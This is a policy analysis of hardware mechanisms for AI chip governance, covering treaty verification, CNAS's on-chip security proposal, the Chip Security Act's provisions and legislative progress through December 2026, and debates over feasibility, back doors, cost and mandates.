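Two countries might agree that neither will train a model above a certain size without telling the other. Each has a strong reason to cheat if it thinks the other will, so neither is likely to accept the other's word. Letting foreign inspectors read the code and data would show whether each country had complied, but it would also give away the model. CNAS suggests that a TEE could solve this by signing a claim about a training run, such as the amount of computation or the dataset used, while keeping everything else secret.

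Current rules contain nothing like this. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A 2023 US executive order required reports above a threshold until the next administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari points out that both relied on developers' self-reported figures.

Cloud companies already collect some indirect evidence. According to Ansari, classifiers that use power, network and processor readings have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against an owner who disguises the work. The H100 has counters that record how many operations it performs, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and turns them off in confidential mode, and firmware can access them. A treaty would therefore need a new kind of counter that the owner cannot alter and that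 reports only a total.

Among 20 proposed mechanisms, Ansari finds that the ones a treaty needs most, such as on-chip counters and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, are also the least developed. Partly for this reason, Ansari argues that treaties should settle for tamper-evident hardware, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than wait for tamper-proof chips.

Random inspections would probably detect accelerators altered to hide a large training run. An H100 performs at most 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second, so a run of 10^25 operations takes at least 58,000 GPU-days, or about 585 H100s for 100 days. If a country altered 585 of the 10,000 accelerators in a data centre to hide such a run, and inspectors opened 50 at random, they would have about a 5% chance (0.9415^50) of missing every altered one. Real training runs are less efficient, so the country would have to alter more accelerators.

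The calculation assumes that tampering always leaves visible marks and that inspectors know about the data centre. Seals are useless on accelerators that a country has not declared. Inspectors would need other methods to find those, such as looking from above for the heat of a hidden data centre, which Ansari also lists.

### What each aim needs from the hardware

| Aim | What the hardware must do | TPM | TEE | Tamper-responsive hardware |
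|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect weights | Keep weights unreadable to others while in use, and prove this before receiving the key | Supplies boot records and stored keys only | Supplies it against intruders and host staff, but current designs exclude devices attached to the memory bus | Adds protection against people who can touch the machine |
| Find diverted chips | Keep a separate signing key inside each chip and answer quickly | Of little use in the host, because the owner can move the card to another server | Not needed, although the accelerator's attestation key can sign the reply | Makes the key harder to extract |
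| Check agreements | Measure the owner's work accurately without revealing the model | Records boot software but not the amount of work | Could run the checking program, but current designs do not withstand an owner who attacks the hardware | Needed where inspectors cannot visit |

A rule meant only to catch smugglers need not require confidential computing, because a chip's location doesn't have to be protected by encryption, and a rule meant to protect weights need not require location checks. A single law covering both goals would probably set requirements that are too strict for some chips and too weak for others.

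### CNAS's plan

In January 2024, CNAS made the most detailed case for building these mechanisms into chips. It argued that export controls work only if they cover many products and countries, which reduces American chipmakers' sales and encourages other countries to build supply chains without them. If chips could enforce conditions on their own use, the government could restrict particular users and let everyone else buy them.

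CNAS proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was current and, where the rules required an operating licence, the licence was valid. CNAS argued that the leading chips already had many of the necessary parts. Making those parts withstand attacks by a determined owner would be hard, but CNAS estimated that leading firms could do it with 18 months to 4 years of technical work.

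It wanted this to happen in stages. Chips going to risky destinations would first get a simple licence check by firmware update. Tamper-evident chips would come next, for places that inspectors could visit, and tamper-proof ones later. Its recommendations to the US government were:

- An executive order should set up a working group, led by NIST, to get these mechanisms into all export-controlled data-centre AI chips.
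- The Commerce Department should promise chipmakers access to certain export markets if they build specified security features, so that the prospect of sales pays for the research.
- NIST should help to fund work that can happen outside the chipmakers, such as tamper-proof enclosures.
- The government should pay people to find flaws in existing AI chips, starting with a public prize, and should grant export licences according to how well a chip's protections hold up.
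- American diplomats should agree on standards with the countries that supply the industry, especially Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan.

The promise of market access is the cleverest of these, because chipmakers lose a lot of money to export controls and so would have a reason to do the work well. But a government that has promised access in return for a feature will be reluctant to admit that the feature doesn't work, which is a good argument for paying outsiders to attack the feature before making the promise.

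Nearly three years later, CNAS's estimate has been neither confirmed nor refuted, because the estimated period begins only when chipmakers start the work in earnest. Ansari estimates that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. On those figures, a programme that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari also warns that hardware rules are feasible only while a few countries and companies control the production of advanced chips, and that this control may not last much longer than the work would take.

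### The Chip Security Act

Congress has taken up a much smaller measure, the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The bill originally required location verification on advanced chips before export, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. A later text covers a broader range of methods and is more cautious about hardware. In June, the bill's main House sponsor, Huizenga (2026), proposed adding this text to the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*.

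Under that text, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism would have to reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the product to a country of concern. The department could accept regular audits at the customer's site, timed replies to a trusted landmark server, or other methods that give "significant confidence".

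The department could also accept periodic attestations, meaning here statements by a company rather than signed reports from a chip. These would have to come from a US company, its subsidiary or another firm that the department considers reliable. The text also requires proof that the US company or its subsidiary keeps continuous control of the chips, so a shell company in Malaysia could not comply just by stating that it still had its GPUs.

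| Time after the Act becomes law | What the Commerce Department must or may do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Must report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Must publish proposed regulations |
| 1 year | Must issue the final rule and require the mechanisms |
| 2 years, then yearly for three years | Must assess improvements, including what it would cost to defeat them on a large scale |
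| Up to 2 years after that assessment | May require the improvements |

The text does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a *geofence* (a feature that restricts a chip to certain places) or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware. It does not ban such requirements either, because the same passage leaves the department's other enforcement powers unchanged. The text's requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, and its definition of covered products excludes CPUs.

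The consequences of a missing reply from a chip are less settled. The final rule "may" require companies to tell the government when a mechanism fails to confirm a chip's location, after a reasonable time for repairs. Leaving this requirement optional would be odd, since a smuggled chip is most likely to show up as a missing reply.

As of 4 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to passing but was not law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March. Chairman Brian Mast said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that exporters need confidence that chips will not reach the Chinese military. Supporters then tried to attach the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, Congress's annual defence bill.

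The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's version a week earlier, mainly over the war in Iran. By then, senior senators had agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two related bills in a package of amendments, according to *Tech* (2026), an article posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. In November, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had discussed the measures with Congress but had not endorsed them.

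On 3 December, only the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee still had to approve putting all three bills in the final defence package. The bills had changed little, according to people who spoke to Eastland for *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The same day, the Senate majority leader took the first procedural step towards a vote on a larger bill that might carry the package. He hoped to publish the text that weekend, before government funding ran out on 11 December, but the parties were still negotiating over the war, Richman (2026) reported in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*.

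Congress had therefore not published the final text, which may differ in detail from Huizenga's version. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so the measure is likely to pass. But Eastland also notes that in 2025 Nvidia and the White House got a different chip measure removed from that year's bill.

The two related bills would restrict sales and contain no security requirements for hardware. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues, who describe a revised version of the bill, say it would be permanent. The Match Act would press allied countries to restrict their sales of chipmaking equipment.

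The Chip Security Act would reveal where a diverted chip is but would not disable it. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, wants to go further next year. The bill he plans would require an advanced processor to verify its operating licence before going online, according to Infobae. This would bring back the kill switch, which the current Act was written to avoid requiring.

### Can chipmakers do it?

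In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act. Its letter described the requirements as new, untested and possibly unworkable, according to Infobae. But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in private technical talks that the company could of course do it, though they never put that in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account, so only his recollection is available.

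The public evidence mostly favours Foster. Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns for the Act, quotes Nvidia as saying that location verification by software is "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence at foreign neoclouds is also hard to reconcile with the claim that tracking may be unworkable.

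Trade associations have also asked for proof that the technology works at a global scale before the law takes effect. The Center for AI Safety calls this a catch-22, because nobody will deploy it globally until a law requires it. That reply is fair, but the industry is right that nobody has published a test of location checks against a smuggler who tries to evade them.

Huizenga's text partly addresses the problem by requiring only techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law. If timed replies proved unreliable, the department could use audits instead. The feasibility objection is much stronger against a requirement for tamper-responsive accelerators, which no chipmaker sells.

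### Back doors and single points of failure

A *back door* is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal security. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market, had any back doors. A reader commenting on Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) quotes the Chinese claim that American AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia denied the claim. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked* reports that the company's chief security officer wrote that there is no such thing as a "good" secret back door.

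CNAS replies that neither verification nor operating licences need secrecy. The maker can publish how they work, and the owner can see every message that leaves the chip. This answers the charge of spying fairly well, at least if the maker does publish. It doesn't answer the engineering objection, because someone who takes control of a shutdown mechanism can use it even if its design is public.

Ansari raises a similar concern about flexHEG, in which a single guarantee processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world. One processor is easier to enclose and protect than thousands of separate circuits, but if it fails or an attacker defeats it, nothing else enforces the rule. CNAS's security module has the same weakness.

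The harm from a security failure depends on what the mechanism can do. An attacker who breaks a location check may learn where some chips are or hide a few that have moved, whereas one who breaks a licensing system may be able to stop data centres across a country. It makes sense to accept the risk of a location check on today's evidence, but to demand much better evidence before accepting the risk of a licensing system.

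### Owners' control and buyers' trust

Owners may reasonably object to a component in their accelerator that someone else controls. Under CNAS's proposal, owners could not refuse updates, because the module would block old firmware. This would keep security holes closed, but even an honest owner could not reject an update that slowed the chip, broke its software or came from a maker acting under government orders.

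This objection hardly applies to protecting weights. A company that keeps its own weights on its own machines chooses the policy and holds the keys, and a customer who rents a GPU has asked for protection from the GPU's owner. The objection applies fully to licences. It applies partly to location checks, which take away some privacy but don't change how the chip behaves.

Foreign buyers may also go elsewhere. A hospital in Germany or a cloud company in the Gulf may have no wish to smuggle chips but still dislike hardware that reports to the US government. In return, the Act's sponsors offer the prospect of looser export controls and larger, faster shipments to more countries. They argue in the original bill, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), that better detection would make these possible. Huizenga's text calls for the department to recommend such changes but does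 not oblige it to make them. It also lets the department waive the requirements if they burden American firms too much and foreign competitors are selling enough chips without them.

Nvidia's sales to Chinese data centres were already close to zero by August 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, so requiring stronger hardware protection would put few sales there at risk. Chinese distrust is a much bigger obstacle to an agreement between the United States and China, because each country would have to believe reports from the other's chips.

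### Cost and older chips

The official cost estimate is low. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Bureau of Industry and Security would need the equivalent of ten more employees at $240,000 a year each, or $12 million from 2026 to 2031. It also estimates that the Act's mandates would cost private companies less than $214 million a year.

The second figure leaves out what Nvidia would spend to build and run the tracking. Chipmakers already need a licence to export advanced AI chips, and by law the office does not count the conditions of an export licence as a mandate. Its figure therefore covers only firms that must supply information without needing a licence. IAPS's estimate for location checks suggests that Nvidia's cost would also be modest. Tamper-responsive hardware would cost far more, and nobody has a reliable figure for it.

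A requirement would be harder to apply to older chips. No American rule will put a tracking mechanism on GPUs that smugglers have already taken to China. Chips sold legally are easier to regulate, since Huizenga's text would let the department verify the location of products already exported. But the technology is weaker on older chips, because Fleet Intelligence does not perform signed checks on Hopper GPUs. An Nvidia official said in 2025 that the company was examining options for earlier generations, according to PC Gamer.

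A mandate would probably produce results slowly because it could not reach chips already sold, but that is a poor reason to reject it. Developers of frontier models keep replacing their accelerators, so the rule would cover a larger share of computing power each year. Delaying it would add to the number of unprotected chips it cannot reach.

### Mandate, procurement rule or voluntary standard

Only a mandate reaches buyers who don't want to take part. A smuggler's shell company will never volunteer for monitoring or sell computing to the US government, but it has to get its chips from someone who obeys export law. But mandates can fail badly if they write a particular technology into law. The Chip Security Act mostly avoids this by letting the Commerce Department choose the method and requiring regular reviews.

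The Act would not protect model weights in American data centres, because it covers only chips abroad. A procurement rule would protect those weights better. The government could buy AI services only from providers that run them on attested accelerators with firmware examined by an outside reviewer. Chipmakers rarely design a separate product for one customer, so features built for the government would reach other buyers too. Federal cryptography rules already work this way, giving Nvidia a commercial reason to put the H100 through FIPS validation.

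The certificate in that example leaves out much of what protects a customer's weights, so a procurement rule would have to name the required properties and not merely ask for a certificate. Such a rule would also not require AI companies to turn the features on for their own work. These companies have good reasons to protect their weights, but if a stolen model helps someone carry out a cyberattack, other people bear most of the harm. Companies may therefore spend less on protection than the public would want, which is the main argument for eventually making some protection of weights compulsory.

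Voluntary standards are the quickest option to adopt, but also the easiest to abandon. Nvidia's tracking requirement first applied to cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted partner status. Within a month, Nvidia extended it to all foreign neoclouds, while the Chip Security Act had been in Congress for a year and a half. But Nvidia has announced no penalty for companies that refuse, according to TechRadar, and it might become less enthusiastic about tracking if the Act failed.

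On present evidence, a mandate for location checks on exported chips looks justified, provided that a missing reply leads to an inspection rather than a shutdown. The case for compulsory licences or tamper-responsive accelerators is much weaker, because nobody knows what it would cost an owner to defeat them. Huizenga's text would require the Commerce Department to estimate, within two years of enactment, the cost of defeating possible improvements on a large scale. Congress would be wise to see that estimate before it votes on Foster's bill.
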